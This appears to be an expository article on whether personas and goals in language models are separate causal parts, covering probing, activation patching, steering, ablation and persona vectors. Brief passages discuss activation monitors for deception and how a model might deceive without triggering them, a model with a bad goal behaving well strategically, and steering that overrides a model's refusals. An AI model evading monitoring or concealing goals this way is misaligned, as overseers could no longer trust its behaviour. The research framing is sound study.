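# Whether Goals and Personas in Language Models Are Isolable Causal Units

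## What would make a goal or persona a separate causal part of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer users. Researchers have reported patterns inside these networks that seem to correspond to a character trait, such as flattery or malice, or to an aim that the model pursues, and they can change what the model writes by editing these patterns. A trait or aim would be an isolable causal unit if researchers could identify it inside the model, change it by itself and transfer it to other contexts, and if it also drove the model's behaviour in ordinary operation. A successful edit is some evidence that a trait or aim is such a unit, but weaker evidence than it first seems.

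### From tokens to directions

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. In "the trophy would not fit because it was too big", attention lets the position of "it" receive information about the trophy. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

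The layers communicate by addition, an arrangement that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in detail. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back. If e is the token's starting vector and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the layers, the stream after layer L is

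x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

A layer's output stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can use it unless one of them subtracts it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate parts of the space without interfering. The stream's vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

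An activation is a point in this space, and a direction is a line through the space. Multiplying an activation h and a direction v of length one entry by entry, then adding the products (h · v), gives how far h extends along v. A subspace is a small set of independent directions taken together. Researchers work with directions because the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

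Neurons inside the MLP blocks are distinct components, but they still make poor units because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes neurons that respond to both cats and cars, for example. One explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

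The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts lie along directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple form of it, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + … + cₙ. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders that the model adjusts for each input. An early hint came from word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The hypothesis is also attractive because transformer layers take input from the residual stream through linear maps, so a later layer can read a concept that lies along a direction with a single multiplication.

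It is less clear how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has explained the mismatch. There are also outright exceptions, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. Even where a direction exists, a researcher has to look for the right concept to find it. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy.

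Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the location within it, the concept and the data. A phrase like "the sycophancy direction" names only the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

### Personas and goals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses "persona" for any character that a model learns to simulate. In one of its examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue it well, the model needs some understanding of what David is like. According to the essay, the Assistant that answers users is another such character, which later training selects and refines.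 A persona in this sense is a set of traits and a manner that stay consistent over many replies.

A goal is a represented outcome that guides which actions the model selects. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, identify two distinguishing features of goals. Goals control behaviour rationally, unlike desires that never affect behaviour or habits that persist after they stop making sense. They also combine with one another and with new knowledge about the world. Psychologists use this to distinguish goals from habits in rats. After an experimenter moves the water in a maze, a rat that soon gives up its old route shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps running it shows a habit.

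Combining goals also differs from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with two routes to the same big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. Averaging the routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, whereas combining the goals leads it to plan a new route that collects all three. An edit that only blends two ways of acting has not reached a goal in this sense.

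A persona may include goals, as David's does, but a trait like sarcasm affects every reply without aiming at any particular state of the world. Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could have a goal that none of its personas has. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that chooses whichever persona will hold the user's attention. The system as a whole would then work towards engagement. So a persona direction, even a well-attested one, does not show that the model has a goal.

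Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a goal is a separate causal part of a model. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their capabilities towards the goal in their instructions, and found that most of the models they tested did not use them fully. This measure does not show where a model stores the goal, or whether it stores one at all. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small text mazes to a target square. When they left a key in a maze with no door to open, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Either a subsidiary goal of fetching keys or a habit left over from puzzles in which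 keys matter would produce this pattern. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with a bad goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal, which is a more serious reason to look inside the model.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is always an internal fact about what someone believes or wants. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, like whether they have a virus, and observers can be right or wrong about it. On the second, it depends on interpretation, like whether someone has style or talent. Researchers who look for an isolable causal unit treat goals the way the first view treats beliefs.

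### A thermostat and a lookup table

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as getting the room to 70 degrees. Jonathan Bennett uses a stricter standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thinks we are justified in saying an animal wants food when it seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and no single mechanical explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat would hardly meet this standard, but it is still a good first example because all its parts are easy to see.

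Two devices can each switch a heater on and off. The first stores a set point, 20°C, in a register and turns the heater on whenever the sensor reads below that. The second stores a table that lists "on" for each whole degree from 5 to 19 and "off" for each from 20 to 35, and it has no set point. In an ordinary house, nobody could tell the two apart by watching the heater.

Only the first device has a goal that someone can change by itself. If the owner now wants 23°C, she changes one number in the first device, but in the second she has to rewrite the lines for 20, 21 and 22. If she rewrites only the line for 21, the heater comes on at 21 and stays off at 20, which doesn't match any target temperature. She could replace the whole table, and the room would then settle at 23, but that would replace the device's entire behaviour. The first device also still turns the heater on at 2°C, while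 the second has no line for that temperature.

The comparison yields six criteria for an isolable causal unit.

| Criterion | Test | In the set-point thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A researcher can point to a place whose content varies with the goal or persona. | One register holds the number 20. |
| Necessity | Removing that content removes the behaviour. | With the register blank, the device stops regulating. |
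| Sufficiency | Writing in other content produces the matching behaviour. | Writing 23 brings the room to 23°C. |
| Specificity | Little else changes. | The clock and the temperature display stay correct. |
| Transfer | The same edit works in contexts other than the one where the researcher found it. | The new number works in another house and in colder weather. |
| Ordinary use | The model itself relies on that content when nobody intervenes. | The device compares every reading with the register. |

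In a neural network, each of these is a matter of degree, and failing one is not always evidence against a separate unit. Suppose the thermostat had a spare copy of its set point and used it whenever the main register was blank. Erasing the main register would not change the heater's behavior, even though that register had been controlling it. The same problem arises when information is spread across many places in a language model.

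A goal can be hard to find depending on where the network stores it. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. If the factory had wired the set point into the circuit, watching the register would not reveal it. Likewise, a researcher who searches only activations may miss a goal until some situation activates it.

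Specificity means something different for a persona, because a persona affects several traits at once. An edit to a persona is specific if it changes those traits together and leaves everything else alone, such as the model's arithmetic or its French. Similarly, a thermostat might have a holiday mode that lowers the set point, slows the fan and dims the display. The mode is a part of the device if one switch controls all three settings, but it is only a name for the owner's habits if she changes each setting separately and tends to do so on the same day.

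### Control handles and causal units

A control handle is anything in a model that changes the model's behaviour when someone edits it. A causal unit is a part that the model itself uses to control its behaviour. The lookup-table device shows that the two can differ. If someone tampers with its sensor so that every reading is three degrees too low, the heater stays on until the room reaches 23°C, just as it would if the device had a set point and someone had raised it. The tampering has the same effect in other houses. But the device has no set point. The tampering changed its reading of the room temperature, which is the closest thing it has to a belief. A display connected to the same sensor would reveal this by showing 20°C when the room is at 23°C.

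Chalmers stresses that, for AI safety, believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal. Finding the concept of war active in a model, or making the model act warlike by adding that concept, does not show whether the model has the belief or the goal.

Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. If a linear readout can recover a concept from an activation, the information has formed there, but it takes an intervention to find out whether later layers use it. Even a successful intervention is weak evidence on its own. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a theorem showing that if researchers may match parts of a network to parts of an algorithm in any way they please, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm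 for it. Some way of controlling the network in the algorithm's terms then always exists in principle. Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether an account of the internals predicts what the system does with inputs that nobody has tried, which is why transfer is among the criteria.

Which criteria matter depends on the application. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic monitors activations for signs of traits such as deception when it audits models before release. For this kind of monitoring, the trait must meet the criteria of location and ordinary use. If the model can deceive without using the monitored direction, the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that it isn't deceiving. Sufficiency hardly matters here, because monitoring reads the activations without changing them.

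For someone who wants to remove a bad trait, a handle on the trait is often enough, even if the trait is not a separate causal part of the model, provided that the handle is specific to that trait and also works on new prompts. A handle that works only on the prompts used to find it is dangerous, because the trait will seem to be gone until the model is given other prompts.

Attributing an aim to a model requires the most evidence. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents an order to kill humans or an order not to. A developer or regulator who claims that a model was trying to bring about an outcome needs evidence that the model represented that outcome and that this representation was selecting its actions before anyone intervened.

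## How do patching, steering and ablation test what a representation does?

Researchers test a suspected persona or goal by reading a model's activations, replacing them, adding to them or deleting part of them. Each operation takes a line or two of vector arithmetic. No single operation can establish all six criteria, and some can produce the same impressive result in a model with no persona or goal.

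### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a reply flatters the user, a common choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, training sets w and b, and the function σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

A probe that is accurate on new prompts shows that the information is present, which supports only the criterion of location. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. The same could easily happen with a persona, since a model that has just read a flattering letter may represent flattery without being about to flatter anyone.

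### Replacing a whole activation

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, the source, and stores its activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, the base, but at a chosen layer and token position she overwrites the activation with the stored one:

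h_base ← h_source

The rest of the run continues as usual. If the model now favors "Paris" over "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark, and later layers used it. A whole-state patch copies the entire activation, without learning or selecting a part of it to copy.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model stores the prompt's language. This makes a persona hard to isolate, because a prompt that makes a model sarcastic usually also differs from a neutral one in length, topic and vocabulary, and patching will pick up all of these differences together.

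A common score is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. *Test, then Route* (2026) writes it as

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

where LD is the logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. If Paris minus Rome is −4 in the base run, 6 in the source run and 3.5 after the patch, then R = 7.5/10 = 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probabilities, because adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. It has a weakness of its own. A patch that merely damages the model will pull down a confident answer, and this looks like movement towards the other one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices of method and metric can change the conclusions that researchers draw.

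Patching activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour, each is sufficient, but disrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If the behaviour needs both heads, each is necessary, but restoring only one doesn't produce it. Language models do contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

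A whole-state patch can therefore support claims about location, sufficiency and necessity, and about transfer if it works in quite different prompts. A necessity result is also some evidence of ordinary use, because the patch disrupts an otherwise unmodified run. But the method cannot show specificity. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that such a replacement may carry semantic content, computational status and other context together.

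A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why models sometimes produce what an instruction tells them to avoid. Undoing the instruction's effect at a single token position changed nothing in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get information about the instruction from other positions. In runs where the model had obeyed, the same patch at layer 27 raised the probability of the unwanted output by 0.38.

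### Why patching a whole layer locates nothing

Suppose a researcher patches every token position at one layer, and the model's prediction becomes exactly what it was in the source run. This looks like proof that the layer holds the persona. In fact it follows from the way transformers work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update from one layer to the next, which, leaving out normalisation, is

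x_(l+1) = x_l + A(x_l) + F(x_l + A(x_l))

where x_l holds the residual streams of all the token positions, A is the attention step and F is the MLP. The right-hand side contains nothing from the run except x_l. If every entry of x_l comes from the source run, then x_(l+1) equals its value in the source run too, and so does every later layer, up to the output. Recovery is 100 per cent at layer 3, at layer 30 and in a network with random weights. The guarantee covers the next token. If the model goes on writing, the new tokens pass through the early layers, where they can still attend to the base prompt, so the two runs may drift apart.

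Patching the whole residual stream would give about 100 per cent recovery however the model stored the information, so researchers can easily misread this result. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, reports about 100 per cent recovery from full-layer patches at every layer and calls this consistent with a highly distributed representation.

Gao and Gao (2026) describe a less obvious version in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models a list of sentences, each with an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and asked for the label of a new sentence. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed Qwen3-4B's preference between the answers by 7.18 nats, a unit of log-probability. They got the same change by keeping the original prompt and replacing the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads from a position) at the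 label positions in every layer with those from the swapped prompt. They then proved that the two changes must match in any transformer, because the prompts were identical everywhere else, so the patch only confirmed that their code worked.

A patch can locate information only if it leaves unchanged other places that could have carried it, as the restricted patches did. Replacing only the values in layers 21 to 29 produced 86 per cent of the change. For the eight attention heads that responded most sharply to the right labels, patching the values moved the preference 2.16 nats in the expected direction, while patching the keys moved it 0.56 nats the other way. So those heads read a label's identity from the values.

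Patching only the last token position is a restriction of this kind in the early layers, but not after the last layer, where a patch always succeeds because the output matrix reads only that position to predict the next token. In between, a layer-by-layer sweep shows when the information has reached that position but not how it got there. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) patched the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to find where it is determined whether the model follows the context or its prior knowledge. The sweep showed a switch after layer 16, but could not show that attention heads in layers 13 to 16 had brought the information in.

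### Replacing only part of an activation

Subspace patching copies the source activation along a few chosen directions and keeps the base activation everywhere else. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, each of length one and perpendicular to the rest, the formula is

h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying a vector by VVᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. Patching this part provides evidence for the same criteria as patching the whole state, and it narrows the location from a site to a subspace. It can also provide evidence of specificity if the researcher checks that other behaviours don't change.

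Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the directions to patch by learning them from the patch's effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with a named intermediate variable. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the algorithm gives the answer that should result if that variable took its value from the source. DAS then runs the network on the base, rotates its activations with a matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates with those of the source, rotates back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts R until the outputs match the algorithm's answers as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The share of patches that give the predicted answer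 is the interchange intervention accuracy.

One of their examples shows why the rotation matters. A tiny network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1, but its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives an output of −0.26, which still means "false", but swapping along the rotated direction that encodes the first input gives 0.08, which means "true".

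On a larger task, deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy with DAS, against 60 per cent for the best grouping of neurons found by brute-force search. They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A search can therefore find directions that control the output if it has enough random structure to work with. Researchers have to test learned directions on new pairs of inputs, and even then the patch may be working through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

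They also give a warning based on BERT, an older language model. DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split that subspace almost completely into two parts, each representing the identity of one word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. A subspace that seems to hold a goal could likewise hold facts that later layers use to determine what the model does.

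DAS also requires researchers to choose the size of the subspace by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training.

### Difference of means and steering

A cheaper way to get a direction is to average. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies a standard recipe to seven behaviours, including flattery (which researchers call sycophancy) and refusal. Each prompt comes with two opposed answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two answers to the same prompt, the direction is

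v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

A persona vector is a difference of means of this kind. If the differences for individual pairs point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of two equally long differences that point in opposite directions and average to zero. A vector much shorter than the typical difference within a pair is a sign that the examples do not share one direction. By itself, a difference of means supports only a claim about location, and supports it weakly, because almost any two collections of text have different average activations.

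Steering adds the vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Researchers may also take v from a sparse autoencoder. Residual streams differ in scale between layers and models, so Raj also reports the length of αv as a fraction of the stream's typical length, which makes strengths comparable.

If steering towards a trait makes the trait appear, that is evidence of sufficiency. With tests on new kinds of prompts and on other behaviours, steering can also support transfer and specificity. It can't show necessity, since the model may have other ways to produce the trait. It can't show ordinary use either, because it tests only how later layers respond to a vector that someone has added, much as the lookup-table thermostat responded to a faulty sensor.

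### Removing a direction

Directional ablation takes a direction out of the activation. With v̂ for the direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Afterwards the activation has no component along v̂. Activation capping is a gentler variant that only keeps this component within a set range. Researchers can also ablate a whole part of the network, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

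If a behaviour disappears when a representation is ablated, that is evidence that the behaviour depends on the representation and, to some extent, that the model ordinarily uses it. But the result can mislead whether the behaviour disappears or persists. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) points out that ablation can put a model in an unnatural state, so the behaviour may disappear because the model no longer works properly.

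The opposite failure, in which ablation leaves the information in place, is easier to overlook. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models on tasks such as counting bracket depth, removed the direction that a probe had found, and trained a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case Jiang checked, for instance 0.988 against 0.987. This can happen if an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation then leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the second copy. If the model also reads the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never needed y.

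Jiang addresses this by repeatedly removing the probe's direction and retraining the probe until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting the subspace spanned by the removed directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3 per cent. In one of the models, deleting the first direction alone had reduced accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. The procedure finds only information that a linear probe can detect, so information that the model stores in some other form can remain.

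### A worked example

In a toy model whose activations have two entries, two flattering replies give the activations (6, 3) and (2, 5), with mean (4, 4). Two plain replies to the same prompts give (2, −1) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 0). The difference of means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

A new prompt gives the activation h = (2, 1). Its component along v̂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1. The table shows the result of each edit to this activation. The patches use the flattering reply's activation, (6, 3), as their source.

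| Edit | Calculation | Result | Along v̂ | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Whole-state patch | copy the source | (6, 3) | 6 | −3 |
| Subspace patch | (2, 1) + (6 − 2)(0.6, 0.8) | (4.4, 4.2) | 6 | −1 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (2, 1) + (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 7 | −1 |
| Ablation | (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1 |

The whole-state patch also changed the perpendicular component. If that component encodes the conversation's topic, the model may flatter the user about the wrong topic.

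Steering moved the component along v̂ to 7, higher than in either flattering reply (6 and 5.2), so the model is now in a state that none of the examples produced. Gao and Gao avoid this by measuring how much the component differs between paired prompts and steering by that amount.

Ablation went too far in the opposite direction by setting the component to 0, when the plain replies have components of 0.4 and 0.8. Setting it to their average, 0.6, would give (1.16, −0.12), which probably better represents the model without flattery.

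### Controls

Any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo with a random vector, which shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the steering strengths. The directions under study still beat it by wide margins (23.7 points one way and 17.8 the other, at the lower of those strengths), but their effect would have been hard to judge without that comparison. A single random vector is a weak control, since another might have a different effect.

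Raj compared steering vectors in 109 settings with three kinds of control. The first was 20 random directions per setting, matched in length to the real vector. The second was 20 vectors per setting built from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour. The third was random vectors scaled to disturb the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls were near zero. Disturbance alone therefore cannot explain the result, but Raj notes that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

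Ablating attention heads also requires matched controls. Gao and Gao picked out six heads that seemed to write information about each sentence to its label, but removing them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

Testing whether a patch transfers something specific requires a control patch from a source prompt that shares everything except that thing. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for arithmetic with clock times. Removing five of them hurt performance, and restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Moving activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, which shows that the patch had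 moved the general context of the prompt rather than addition itself.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses source prompts that keep the rule but change all the words. For a persona, the equivalent would be a source conversation with the same character on an unrelated topic.

Prompts used to find a direction, or to choose its layer and strength, can't also be used to test it. Raj fixed these choices before running the final test, and the average gain fell only from 0.125 to 0.124. But prompts from the same dataset are an easy test of transfer. When Raj built flattery vectors from questions about one subject and tried them on another, the typical vector kept a little under half of its effect, even among those that had clearly worked on their original subject. The answer format can matter as much as the subject. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026)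 subtracted the average effect of five random vectors and found a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer encoding and about zero with a reversed one. A vector that acted only on the behaviour should work with either encoding.

Testing whether an intervention is specific to a trait requires measuring its effect on unrelated abilities. Raj chose intervention strengths that lowered scores on three general benchmarks by at most 3 percentage points. On new questions, 40 of the 55 settings stayed within that limit and still changed the behaviour. The same settings lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection, by about 10 points on average, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

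Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a steered model still writes sensibly, so researchers also need to examine free text. In Raj's experiment, 12 of 288 sets of replies contained at least one that was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. In free text, steering for flattery worked in both directions, but steering for hallucination did not. Unsteered models scored 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the score to about 2.08. This looks more like a general disturbance of the models than control of hallucination.

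Those scores came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded each reply without information about the steering. Raj did not compare its grades with human ones. An automated judge might score garbled or merely enthusiastic text as showing the trait, so a steering vector could appear to work without producing the trait. To check for this, people who don't know which replies came from a steered model should rate a sample of them, and the researcher should report how often their ratings agree with the judge's.

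## Does changing a persona direction change how the model behaves?

Adding a persona vector to a model's activations can greatly change its replies. In one experiment, it raised a model's average carelessness score from 3 to 96 out of 100. It is less clear whether adding the vector changes only the intended trait, and whether the model relies on the same direction without steering.

### From a description to a vector

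*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The method starts from only a plain-language description of a trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reused it for ten personality traits and described each step.

A strong language model uses the description to write five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. For the trait "consistent", one prompt in a pair tells the model to favour traditional methods and the other tells it to favour novel ones. One question is how a teacher should design a curriculum for the coming school year. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference in mean activation between the replies that show the trait and those that suppress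 it. The researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering works best, and use the other half of the questions for testing.

Feng and colleagues steered with each vector and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the ten traits.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
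| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

These scores are probably not an artefact of the automated judge. Three human experts rated 200 replies without knowing how strongly the researchers had steered each one, and their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with the judge's.

This is good evidence of sufficiency for carelessness and nervousness. The experiment can't test sufficiency for dependability because the model already scores close to the top of the scale. Subtracting the dependable vector lowers the score only to 68.9, so the model stays fairly dependable. Steering also can't determine necessity.

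The self-interested vector hardly changes the model's behavior, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But on a different test with Llama 3 8B, their vector for the same end of the scale scored 4.75 out of 5. The weak effect may be specific to one model or one way of measuring.

### Traits that steering cannot move

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. Twenty-eight traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others were "natural", meaning the model already scored at least 70 and steering added little.

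All nine task-related traits, including "goal-oriented", were natural in both models. Because the models already displayed these traits without steering, steering upwards cannot show whether a direction carries them. Being goal-oriented is also a way of working, which a model could have whatever its particular goal was.

Zeng and colleagues could not compute an evil vector directly from gpt-oss because the model refused to write the evil examples they needed. They instead computed the vector in a publicly available variant that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that average, so most replies must have been either thoroughly evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the remaining refusals, the model wrote in its reasoning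 that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course. The vector thus transferred between two closely related models, but it did not override every other influence on the reply.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of equal length as a control. This omission matters more for hallucination than for malice, because a random vector could easily make a model hallucinate but is unlikely to make it consistently malicious. In Raj's experiment, steering in either direction raised hallucination.

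Measuring a model's activations along a persona vector can provide a different kind of evidence from adding the vector. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect behaviour changes caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent them. If a model's activations shift along a direction and its behaviour changes to match without steering, that is evidence about ordinary use that steering cannot provide. It is still a correlation, since training may have changed other things at the same time.

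### How many dimensions do characters span?

Whereas Chen and colleagues began with single traits, Lu and colleagues began with whole characters and asked how they differ inside the model. They compiled 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining the prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. They did this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

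A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations for full and partial performances separately, so one role could yield two vectors. After dropping roles with too few usable replies, they had 377 to 463 vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. They call the result a persona space, and it has few dimensions compared with the thousands in the residual stream. But these counts describe average characters, because each role vector averages many replies to the same questions, which removes most of the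 variation between replies.

The first component had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. The three models have different activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues could not compare their components directly. Instead, they measured how closely each role's vector aligned with the component in each model, then correlated these alignments across models. For the first component, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for every pair of models. The similarity was weaker for later components. For the third, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component had almost nothing in common with either.

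Using the same roles and questions everywhere probably contributes to the agreement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because then the later components would agree just as well. On the first component, the average activation of the models' usual character lay only 3 per cent of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered, but it was nearer the middle on the next nine.

This structure seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed replies from the finished Gemma into its base version, which has had no assistant training, and found nearly the same components. Because the base model only read these replies, the result shows that it distinguishes the characters in a text. This is evidence of where the model represents characters, but not that it ordinarily uses those representations to produce one.

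### What a fifth to a third of the variance means

In ordinary chats, most of the variance in activations lies outside persona space. Lu and colleagues took 18,777 Assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found that the persona components explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of this variance, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest relates to the content and syntax of the replies.

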